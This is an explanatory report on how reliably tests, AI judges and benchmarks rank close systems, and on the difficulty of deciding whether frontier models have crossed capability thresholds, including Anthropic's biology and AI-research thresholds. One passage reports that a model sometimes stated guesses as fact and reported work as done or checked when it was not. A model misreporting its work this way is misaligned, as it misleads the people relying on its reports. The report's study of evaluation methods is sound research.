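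The evidence is thin, as Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge. SummEval's 16 systems form 120 pairs, so the closest fifth contains only 24. A tau of 0.08 means that ROUGE ordered roughly 13 of them correctly and 11 incorrectly. Even if ROUGE's true accuracy on such pairs were 65%, a result this low would not be surprising.

Deutsch and colleagues selected pairs of systems that were close in the metric's score, because the score is what a researcher sees, whereas the range formula concerns systems that are close in true quality. Some pairs with nearly equal scores are also nearly equal in quality, so the small gap in score is accurate and their order hardly matters. Other pairs differ greatly in quality, and the metric has failed to separate them. The fall in tau counts both kinds together.

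### When the human ratings are at fault

Human ratings are least reliable for comparing systems of similar quality. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, point out that the average of enough human ratings would be correct, but that averages vary a good deal from one batch to the next. A metric's scores hardly vary, but they may unfairly favour certain systems. Wei and Jia found that translation metrics could pick the better of two systems more accurately than human raters when the raters had made few judgments or the systems were close in quality.

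Suppose that people rate translations from 0 to 100, that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25, and that one system is truly better than another by one point. With 100 ratings per system, the better system has the higher average only 61% of the time. With 1,500 ratings per system, about the number that the 2019 translation contest collected for many of its systems, it has the higher average 86% of the time. A metric that picked the better system in about 70% of such pairs would be more accurate than 100 ratings per system but less accurate than 1,500.

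If a researcher used the smaller set as the reference standard, that metric would seem to be right only 54% of the time, by the formula for label errors in the previous section. ROUGE is also right 54% of the time on the close pairs in SummEval. A low tau on close pairs can therefore come from a bad metric, noisy ratings or both.

For ROUGE, the explanation is probably mostly that the metric is bad. Wei and Jia separated the sources of disagreement between metrics and human verdicts across all pairs of systems in several years of translation contests and in SummEval. BERTScore disagreed with the human verdict on 10% of the translation pairs and BLEU on 14%, while ROUGE disagreed on 30% of the summary pairs. Errors in the human verdicts accounted for less than one percentage point in each case. These figures are averages over all pairs, so the share due to human error could be larger among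 close pairs. But they show that ROUGE often goes wrong for reasons that more human ratings would not fix.

### Choosing between answers to one prompt

AI judges now do much of the work that metrics once did, but they are often used for a narrower task than ranking whole systems. A program generates several answers to one prompt, the judge scores each, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tests how well a judge's overall correlation predicts success at this task.

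The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four reasonable answers from Llama models, each with a reference score, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, and 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

Landesberg measured the practical cost as the share of the possible gain that the judge recovers:

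Recovery = (average quality of the judge's picks − average quality of random picks) / (average quality of the best answers − average quality of random picks)

GPT-5 recovered 21.0%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of the prompts, when guessing would have done so for about a quarter.

The overall correlation was higher because it also reflects a judge's ability to recognise that some prompts get better answers than others, which does not help in choosing between answers to one prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in GPT-5's scores. About 0.41 of the overall correlation of 0.47 therefore came from agreement about which prompts had good answers, and only 0.06 from agreement about which answer to a prompt was better.

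If 19% of the variance in quality is within prompts, the spread of quality within a prompt is √0.19, or about 0.44, times the overall spread. The table also tests the range formula here, comparing its predictions with the correlations that Landesberg found for GPT-5 and for five other judges, which scored a sample of 500 prompts. The predictions assume that quality varied as much within prompts in the smaller sample as in the larger one.

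| Judge | Overall correlation | Predicted within prompts | Found within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 44% |
| GPT-5 (5,000 prompts) | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 19% |

Every judge was less accurate when comparing answers to the same prompt, though the drop was smaller than the formula predicts. This is probably because some of a judge's errors affect all answers to a prompt equally. If a judge underestimates how hard a question is, it may score all four answers too low, which does not change which one wins.

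When quality varies mostly within prompts, the within-prompt correlation should be only slightly lower than the overall correlation. In a set of mathematics problems with 32 answers each, marked right or wrong against an answer key, 70% of the variance was within prompts. The correlation fell only from 0.38 overall to 0.30 within prompts, close to the 0.33 that the formula gives.

Landesberg also measured the opposite effect by adding extreme cases. Each Chatbot Arena prompt had a fifth answer from a model instructed to be unhelpful. Including these answers raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although its ability to compare two reasonable answers had not changed. Its accuracy on pairs of answers, excluding those it scored as equal, rose from 67.6% to 88.2%. GPT-5 was right about 98.2% of the pairs that included an unhelpful answer, so those pairs must have made up about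 two thirds of the total.

Some of the loss occurred because GPT-5 gave only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Asking it which of two answers was better removed most of the ties and raised recovery from 21% to 61% in a test with two answers per prompt. This agrees with Anand's finding that judges are more consistent when they compare answers than when they score them. But the advantage disappeared in a smaller test with four answers to each of 100 prompts, where GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26% of the gain by scoring answers individually and 12% by comparing every pair.

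Recalibrating the scores without changing their order did not help either. Across the five judges in the smaller sample, it raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged. A developer who relied on the overall correlation would have counted this as a large improvement.

Landesberg also tested cheap judges against GPT-5.2's scores. GPT-5-mini's correlation with those scores was 0.84 overall and 0.54 within prompts, and it recovered 52% of the gain. The pattern therefore also appears when the reference standard is another model. But GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 come from the same company and may share some mistakes, in which case even the 0.54 overstates the smaller model's accuracy.

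### Judges weaker than the models they mark

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often make the same mistakes. Across 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

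The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a judge answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. A weaker model answers 600 correctly, including 40 of the 200 that the judge gets wrong. On 96 of the other 160, it gives the same wrong answer as the judge, which the judge marks as correct. A stronger model answers 900 correctly, including 130 of the 200 that the judge gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 42 of the other 70.

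| | True score | Right answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked right | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60% | 4% | 9.6% | 65.6% |
| Stronger model | 90% | 13% | 4.2% | 81.2% |

The true gap is 30 points, but the gap in the judge's scores is about 16. A perfect model would score only 80%, while an exact copy of the judge would score 100%.

The judge overrates weaker models only because it shares some of their mistakes. If the judge and the weaker model made errors independently on four-option questions, the judge would score the weaker model at about 51%, which is below its true accuracy. Strong models would be underrated even without shared mistakes, because a judge that uses its own answers as the key marks a correct answer wrong whenever its own answer is wrong.

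A developer might test a judge on a range of older models, find that it ranks them well, and then use it on a new model that is better than the judge. The validation would have covered models whose scores the judge inflates, but the judge would lower the new model's score. The size of the error in this experiment may not carry over to judges that read a full answer, since a good argument can show a judge that its own answer was wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend using correct answers to calibrate the results for each pair of judge and model.

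### A method that kept its ranking

Automatic evaluation does not always do worse on strong systems. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to evaluate long AI-written reports based on a collection of news articles. Human assessors usually list the questions a good report on a topic should answer, along with acceptable answers. DoGMaTiQ uses a language model to generate these lists, and a separate program checks how many of the questions each report answers.

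Li and colleagues describe an earlier analysis in which Clarke and Dietz compared human and automatic rankings of 75 systems. Tau was 0.89 for all 75 systems but 0.51 for the top 20, so the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order fell from about 94% to 76%.

DoGMaTiQ's ranking of 59 entries in a 2025 contest had a tau of 0.734 with the ranking from human-written questions. When the researchers kept only the entry each team had marked as its highest priority, which left 12 entries, tau was 0.748. For GINGER, an existing method they adapted for comparison, tau fell from 0.640 to 0.545.

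The result is encouraging, but it is not a strong test of a narrow range of quality. The researchers selected entries by the teams' own priorities, not measured quality, to imitate a situation in which nobody yet knows which systems are best. Taking one entry per team also removes near-duplicates, which are the hardest entries to rank. A version of DoGMaTiQ that picked its questions at random scored 0.591 on the full set and 0.677 on these 12 entries, which suggests that the 12 were easier to rank.

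The sample is small as well. Twelve entries make 66 pairs, and GINGER's fall amounts to about three more pairs in the wrong order. DoGMaTiQ also did slightly worse on the 12 entries by a version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, at 0.687 compared with 0.747.

### Scores for benchmark quality

Several research groups now score the quality of benchmarks, including their discriminability, or ability to tell models apart. Discriminability is worth measuring, but on the usual measures a benchmark earns most of its score by separating models that obviously differ in quality.

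Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, tested 15 benchmarks on 11 models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Their discriminability score is

(standard deviation of the models' scores / average score) × √(share of pairs of models more than 2 points apart)

They regard a result above 0.4 as good and one below 0.2 as minimal.

Suppose six models are tested on two benchmarks. On the first, three models score 10% and three score 90%. On the second, the six models score 40%, 44%, 48%, 52%, 56% and 60%. The first benchmark has a discriminability of 0.62 and the second has 0.14, even though the first cannot distinguish between the three strong models and the second puts all six in order.

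The score depends heavily on which models are included. The formula gives 0.23 when applied to the average results of all 11 models across the 15 benchmarks, but only 0.05 when applied to the five best models on the same questions. A benchmark that discriminates well by this measure may therefore be of little use for choosing between two leading models.

Dividing by the average also gives difficult benchmarks higher discriminability. On ARC, a set of science questions, the models scored from 56% to 95%, a range of 39 points. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, they scored from 9% to 40%, a range of 31 points. SuperGPQA's discriminability was 0.34 and ARC's was 0.11, even though ARC's range was wider.

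Qian and colleagues then built shorter benchmarks from the questions that contributed most to discriminability and that larger models in a family answered correctly more reliably than smaller ones. Model rankings based on about 35% of the questions had an average tau of 0.93 with the original rankings. They called their selection particularly reliable at the extremes, noting that the weakest model always came last.

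Agreement was lower among the five best models. Qwen3-8B fell from second place to fourth on average, which reversed two of the ten pairs and gives a tau of 0.6. The full benchmarks had separated second, third and fourth place by only 1.2 points, so the original order may have been wrong. But the selection method favoured questions on which larger models beat smaller ones, so it may have counted against Qwen3-8B, a small model that did unusually well.

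Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*, measured discrimination more simply. They generated multiple-choice questions about professional practices in teaching, dietetics and caregiving, tested eight models, and subtracted the weakest model's estimated accuracy on each practice from the strongest model's. They treated a gap above 0.5 as unusually strong. In teaching, the median gap was 0.714, and 35 of the 36 practices counted as strongly discriminative.

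Two of the models produced most of that gap. Mixtral-8×7B averaged 20.6% on the teaching questions, about the score expected from random guessing among five options. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 36.3%. The other six models averaged between 67.0% and 73.2%, a range of about 6 points. Chen and colleagues give a 5-point difference between two students as an example of one that teachers often consider minor. The six models may have differed more on particular practices than on average, but the published measure cannot show this because it uses only the highest and lowest results.

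Adding another model to a comparison can never shrink the gap between the strongest and weakest models. If researchers had tested only the six stronger models, adding a program that picks answers at random would have widened the gap in average accuracy from 6 points to 53.

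## Capability evaluations of models close to a threshold

A developer can choose between two models by ranking them, but to decide on safeguards it has to determine whether a single model is above or below a capability threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, based its first safety policy on such thresholds in 2023. They are easy to apply while models are clearly below them. By 2026, Anthropic's newest models were close to more than one of its thresholds, and its tests could no longer show whether the models had crossed them.

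### From a score to a decision

A score can justify a decision only if the developer has said what the score would mean. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Under one of its 28 criteria, a report should state which scores would be strong evidence that a model has the dangerous ability or lacks it, and whether the developer chose those scores before running the test. STREAM covers only how tests are reported, so a developer can meet the standard with a bad test.

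The standard includes an invented example, a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. A score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill, enough to rule it out, because answering the questions is much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, so it cannot rule the skill in and calls for further testing.

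Likelihood ratios explain the asymmetry. Suppose that 99% of models with a dangerous ability pass an easy test. Among models without it, 5% of the weak ones and 90% of those just below the threshold also pass. The table shows the chance that a model has the ability after each result, starting from 50%.

| If the model lacks the ability, it is | Chance after a fail | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|
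| Weak | 1% | 95% |
| Just below the threshold | 9% | 52% |

A fail is still informative near the threshold, but the developer will rarely see one, because nine in ten models just below the threshold pass. The developer learns almost nothing from a pass. If the developer had calculated the 95% figure from earlier, weaker models and applied it to the newest one, that would be spectrum bias.

### Four causes of failure

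A capability evaluation can fail near a threshold for at least four reasons, which need different remedies.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Untested case mix | The developer checked the test on people or on weaker models, and a score means something different for the model at hand | Check the test on models near the threshold |
| Saturation | Models on both sides of the threshold get top marks | Write a harder test |
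| Weak elicitation | The model performs below its full ability because of poor prompts, poor tools, too little time or a tendency to refuse | Improve the test conditions |
| Gap between test and task | The test measures something easier than the real task, or merely different | Test something closer to the real task |

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, while differences between the test and the real task usually make it look more capable. These errors can partly cancel out, so a developer who fixes only one may make the result less accurate.

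### Biology and the "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, partly because it had been unable to tell whether some models had passed its thresholds (Anthropic, 2026). It gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests were too limited to support a strong argument that the risk was high, so the results were equivalent to a medical test result in the indeterminate band.

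The quick tests could no longer show that a model was below the threshold, because models had saturated them. Passing them didn't show that a model had crossed it either, since the threshold concerns what people could actually do with the model's help, which the tests didn't measure directly. Anthropic had also supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory, which is much closer to a reference standard. Its results were ambiguous too, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Applying the findings to those newer models extends them to a case mix that the study didn't test.

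The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 considers two biological and chemical thresholds. One of them, CB-1, concerns helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic writes that it is hard to be fully confident whether any model passes CB-1, and it treats Mythos 5 as if it does.

One of the tests for CB-1 is a set of virology questions on which human experts averaged 22%. Mythos 5 scored 56%. In a person, that score would probably be a good sign of practical skill, because people who know that much virology have mostly learned it in laboratories, but a language model can acquire the knowledge without the practice. The experts' average is therefore a cutoff taken from one case mix (people) and applied to another (language models). Anthropic counts the result as one indicator among several.

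Small changes in how a model answers can also move it across a cutoff. Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable on a longer virology task. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.82 and Mythos Preview 0.81, but the more capable Mythos 5 scored 0.77. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earn marks. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, scored 0.81. If the cutoff were taken literally, these scores would mean that Mythos 5 lost an ability and Mythos 5.1 regained it.

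For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also updated the software that runs the virology questions. Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. These changes don't matter when the cutoff is 22%, but if it were 57%, both models would have crossed it, in opposite directions.

### Is Mythos close to replacing a specialist?

The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the threshold but had not crossed it, and said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

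The strongest piece of evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold was a planning exercise with a beneficial goal, protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to produce a plan. Three of the biologists were generalists and three were specialists in plant disease. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

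With only six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five even if they and the specialists were equally good with the model's help. In a similar exercise with five teams using Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, though the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. Together, the two results suggest that specialists have little advantage over generalists when both use the model. CB-2 concerns a different comparison, between a team with the model and a team with a world-leading specialist.

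Anthropic's case that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold rested largely on expert opinion. Reviewers found that the model rarely produced new ideas and that it carried out plans despite having identified flaws in them. Anthropic was also unable to check before launch whether the model's biological designs would work. It gave less weight to impressive test results because AI models tend to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests. That is reasonable, but if nobody knows how much worse they do, the developer can always discount a high score, so no score can establish that a model has the ability.

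Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 either. It described its automated tests as necessary but not sufficient, and again relied heavily on experts. The experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Two of three chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a 3 on the scale, and the third gave it 0. The median rating is 3 and the mean is 2, both below 4, but an estimate from three people who disagree this widely is very imprecise.

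Weak elicitation may have lowered the ratings. The experts generally used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 with its safety training removed so that it would not refuse. Anthropic suspects that the model's weaknesses were more pronounced in this version, and says this modestly lowers its confidence. On an automated task in biological data analysis, Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure when it had more time and reports of earlier attempts, so its standard score was below what it could achieve.

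Outside experts took part in the biology exercises and graded some of them. But the system card has no independent assessment of Anthropic's overall judgment about biology, like the one it includes for AI research. Because the biology judgment depends so much on how Anthropic interprets a few opinions, an outside review of the unpublished evidence would be especially useful.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November 2026, and Anthropic again judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz's (2026) review of the system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from two new planning exercises. In one, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5.

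The estimate for Mythos 5 averaged 72.5 days, but for a different problem. Estimates in working days can be compared between models only when the task is the same, so the drop from 72.5 to 15 does not mean the newer model is less useful. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but asks how high the estimate would have had to be for Anthropic to conclude otherwise. STREAM asks developers to answer that question for each evaluation, preferably before they run it.

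### AI research and a survey of 16 people

Anthropic has another threshold for models that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. In a February 2026 Risk Report on its models up to Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that these models could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low.

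METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated and that Anthropic's judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

In the survey, employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would both have answered "unlikely", though 45% is not a very low risk.

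Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up only on these answers, which implied a higher risk. Four of the five then agreed that the chance was below 50%, and one never directly answered the question. Such a check can find employees who overestimated the risk but not those who underestimated it, just as a hospital that repeats only its positive tests will never find its false negatives. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

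METR also doubted that employees can judge the upper limits of a model they have barely used. If they have not found the best way to use it, their answers will understate its ability, which is another form of weak elicitation. METR also objected that progress could accelerate dangerously without full automation, for example if AI carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction. A survey about replacing whole researchers would not detect this.

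METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 with no credible report of the model automating a risky field of research. This is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but developers don't have months of public use to examine when they decide whether to release a model.

By the time of Mythos 5, recent models had passed the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research. The company no longer relied on those tests and did not run them for Mythos 5.1. It relied instead on the observations that Mythos was not close to replacing its researchers in daily work and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

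Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it was not. These were real tasks, so the test cases closely match actual use. But without a similar count for human researchers, it is hard to tell how far the model falls short of them.

Anthropic has also built a harder test, CoBench, from technical problems that its own engineers had solved. It expects a model able to replace its research staff to score at least 85%, so a lower score can rule that ability out. Mythos 5.1 scored below 85%. It also scored slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff had the impression that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower than Opus 5 because it carried out shorter investigations, in which case its style of working affected its score,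 as with the virology task.

METR's findings on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic included in the system card, show the gap between tests and real work most clearly. In ten working days of access, METR found that the model did extremely well at a programming contest with a clear numerical score, but was below expert level on an open-ended research task and a test of conceptual reasoning. METR thinks much of AI research offers less feedback than evaluations usually do, and concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate projects lasting several weeks.

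The second observation, about the pace of progress, is also difficult to measure. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5 scored 159.5. Each estimate has a 95% interval about 10 points wide. Errors shared by all three scores would not affect the differences between them, but intervals that wide still make a small change in the trend hard to detect. Anthropic acknowledges that its indicators lag and that a very recent acceleration would be difficult to pick up.

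In early November 2026, according to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for AI research. If 3 is the upper end of a 95% interval that is symmetrical on a ratio scale, the chance that the true factor is above 2 is about 41%. The estimate alone cannot settle whether progress has doubled, so the decision depends on other evidence and on exactly what Anthropic counts as acceleration.

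The thresholds have also changed. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to the thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to improve a definition, but two findings of "not crossed" are comparable only if they are based on the same definition.

### How gaps in testing delay detection

None of these episodes provides a sensitivity or specificity for models near a threshold. Calculating either would require several models whose true state is known, and nobody has established the true state even of Mythos 5. Without measured error rates, a mathematical model can at least show how gaps in testing would affect detection.

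In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) place all AI systems on a single scale of danger. Each test targets one level on the scale. A system always fails tests above its own level and may pass or fail those below it. Evaluators estimate a system's danger as the highest level at which it passes a test.

Let T be the threshold, D the system's true level and r the rate of detection, which measures how densely and how well evaluators test each part of the scale. If r is constant between T and D, the chance that they detect the crossing is

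1 − e^(−r(D − T))

If r varies, its total between T and D replaces r(D − T). Only tests in that range can reveal the crossing, because tests below T provide no evidence of it and the system fails all those above D. With r equal to 2, the chance of detection is zero for a system at the threshold, 18% for one 0.1 units above it, 63% at 0.5 units and 86% at 1 unit. Under this model, tests of any quality will miss most systems that have only just crossed the threshold.

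The paper's illustrations use a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, and AI advances one unit per time step. Detection rates of 2, 0.5 and 0.1 reproduce the paper's reported results. The last row of the table applies the same formula to a stretch with no tests.

| Detection rate above the threshold | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay if detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | under 0.1% | 0.5 steps |
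| 0.5 throughout | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 steps |
| 0.1 up to level 6, then 2 | under 0.1% | 1.4 steps |
| None up to level 7, then 2 | 0.2% | 2.5 steps |

The third row seems to have a shorter delay than the second, even though its tests are worse, because the average leaves out crossings that nobody detects. With so little testing above level 6, most of the crossings that evaluators do detect are early ones. An evaluator should report the share missed along with the average, as should studies that drop their unclear cases.

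Anthropic's situation in biology resembles the last row. Its quick tests measure abilities below the threshold, and the studies that could show a model has crossed it are slow and few. More quick tests would not shorten the delay. Bova and colleagues suggest dividing effort between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers. Testing only for the severe dangers would leave evaluators with a poor idea of how close the frontier was to them.

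The model leaves out some of what happened in 2026. It assumes that tests have no false positives, so any system that passes a test at a given level is at least that dangerous. Anthropic's difficulty was largely that passing a test did not prove this. The simulations of testing over time also assume that a more advanced system will pass every test that an earlier one passed, which was not true of Mythos 5 on the longer virology task. Real abilities also do not lie on one scale. Mythos 5.1 was excellent at tasks with a clear score and weaker at tasks that required judgment. The calculated delays are useful for comparing testing strategies but do not predict how late a real warning would be.

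### Making errors less costly

If a developer cannot avoid errors near a threshold, it can try to make them less harmful. The simplest way is to apply the safeguards before it is sure that they are needed. Suppose that wrongly leaving them off would cost M and wrongly applying them would cost F. Applying them has the lower expected cost whenever the chance that the model has the dangerous ability is above

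F/(F + M)

If leaving safeguards off by mistake would be 20 times as harmful as applying them unnecessarily, the developer should apply them whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above about 5%. A test that cannot distinguish a 30% chance from a 60% chance may still be good enough for this decision, since the developer should apply the safeguards in both cases.

Anthropic took this approach with both biological thresholds. It treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. Although it judged that the model had not reached CB-2, it restricted access to advanced biology in Fable 5, the general-use version of the same model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the November models, in which Fable has biology safeguards and Mythos is available to organisations that apply with a beneficial purpose.

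Google sets alert thresholds below its critical capability levels so that it can notice models before they reach those levels. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels for the same purpose. With a cutoff of 50%, the invented 200-question test from earlier in this report, which has a combined error of 8.7 points, would miss half of all models whose true score is exactly 50%. An alert at 40% would miss only 13% of them, but it would also flag 28% of models with a true score of 35%, compared with 4% at the original cutoff. The extra flags may be acceptable, since an alert leads only to more testing.

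False alarms matter more when they affect users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards were deliberately cautious and sometimes caught harmless requests, but triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most of these alarms could still be false. If one session in 10,000 were a real attempt at misuse and the safeguards caught every one, a 5% rate would mean 499 false alarms for each true one.

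Anthropic made false alarms less disruptive by sending blocked requests in its own apps to a less capable Claude model, so users still got an answer. Two months after the launch, it also made false alarms less frequent. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85%, while still blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that the first version had blocked a lot of harmless biology. But the cut is not a measure of sensitivity, so we can't tell from it how many harmful requests the looser version lets through.

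Precaution also has less obvious drawbacks. Anthropic's system cards explain that once the necessary safeguards are in place, the company may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed the threshold. That is a sensible use of time, but it leaves evaluators with fewer borderline models whose true state is well established, and they need such models to check their tests. Anthropic also found that its uncertainty gave it only a weak argument for asking other companies and governments to adopt similar safeguards.

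Safeguards introduced below the official threshold also leave outsiders unsure what triggered them. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic added protection for Mythos 5 without finding that it had crossed CB-2, and that many real decisions therefore take place in a grey area. It proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. Each new level would have its own borderline cases, but if it required only a modest increase in safeguards, a mistake about it would be less serious than one about CB-2.

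## Measuring precisely at the threshold

Early safeguards reduce the harm from a wrong verdict near a threshold. A better test can make wrong verdicts rarer, but a longer test is not always better. An arithmetic exam for ten-year-olds would provide almost no information about which of two mathematicians is more able, even if it had a thousand questions. Educational testers have a theory for calculating how much information a question provides about a test-taker at a given level.

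### Questions and test-takers on one scale

Item response theory places test-takers and test questions, or "items", on the same scale. A test-taker's position on it is an ability, θ, and an item's position is a difficulty, b. In the two-parameter version of the theory, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The second parameter, a, is the slope, which sets how sharply that chance rises with ability. If a is 1.5, the chance is 82% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 95% when it is two units above. Researchers estimate the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from a record of who answered which items correctly.

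An item is informative about a test-taker if the answer depends strongly on ability and little on luck. The expected score on one item rises by aP(1 − P) for each small unit of ability, and the variance due to luck is P(1 − P). Dividing the square of the first by the second gives the item's information, a²P(1 − P). The information from a whole test is the sum over its items:

Information = Σ a²P(1 − P)

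Standard error of ability = 1 / √information

P(1 − P) is greatest when P is 50%. A raw score is also noisiest there, as with the invented 200-question test near its pass mark, but the score changes so much more with ability that the estimate of ability is most precise.

### A hundred items in the wrong places

Suppose a test has 100 items with a slope of 1.5, and the threshold is at ability 0. Half the items have a difficulty of −2 and half +2. A test-taker at the threshold has a 95% chance on each easy item and a 5% chance on each hard one, so P(1 − P) is 0.045 for both kinds. The information is 100 × 2.25 × 0.045, or 10.2, and the standard error is 0.31. If all 100 items had a difficulty of 0, the information would be 56.3 and the standard error 0.13. The first test would need 553 items to be as precise.

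| Difficulty of the 100 items | Standard error at ability 0 | Standard error at −2 or +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half at −2, half at +2 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| All at 0 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Spread evenly from −2 to +2 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

For a test-taker whose true ability is 0.2, just above the threshold, the split test gives the wrong verdict 26% of the time, compared with 7% for the test with all its items at 0.

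A check on extreme cases would not reveal the split test's weakness. Test-takers at −2 would average 25 correct answers and those at +2 would average 75, with a standard deviation under 4 in each group, so the test would separate them perfectly. It would even estimate their abilities more precisely than the test with all its items at the threshold. A developer who compared the two tests on obviously weak and strong models could easily choose the worse one.

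The evenly spread test is a reasonable compromise for a developer who has several thresholds or doesn't know exactly where the threshold lies on the scale. It needs about two thirds more items than the concentrated test for the same precision at ability 0.

Multiple-choice items are less informative than the two-parameter formula implies, because test-takers can guess. *Lost in Benchmarks* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with two more parameters. One is the chance of guessing correctly, and the other, feasibility, is the highest chance of success a very able test-taker can have, which is below 100% if, for example, the answer key is wrong. With four options and a 25% chance of guessing correctly, an item whose difficulty matches the test-taker's ability provides 0.15a² of information instead of 0.25a². A test made of such items has to be two thirds longer to provide the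 same information.

### What educational testing requires

Precision varies along a test's scale, so a single reliability figure can hide low precision at the pass mark. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by three American professional associations, recommend that test developers report standard errors near each cut score, the educational term for a cutoff (Standard 2.14).

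The *Standards* also call for an estimate of how many test-takers would get the same classification if they repeated the procedure. For the test-taker at 0.2, two versions of the split test would agree 61% of the time, and two versions of the concentrated test 88%. Agreement is easier to measure than accuracy because it doesn't require knowing the true state. But a test can give the same wrong classification twice, so a developer also needs an estimate of how often the classification is correct, like the one Rudner calculated for exams.

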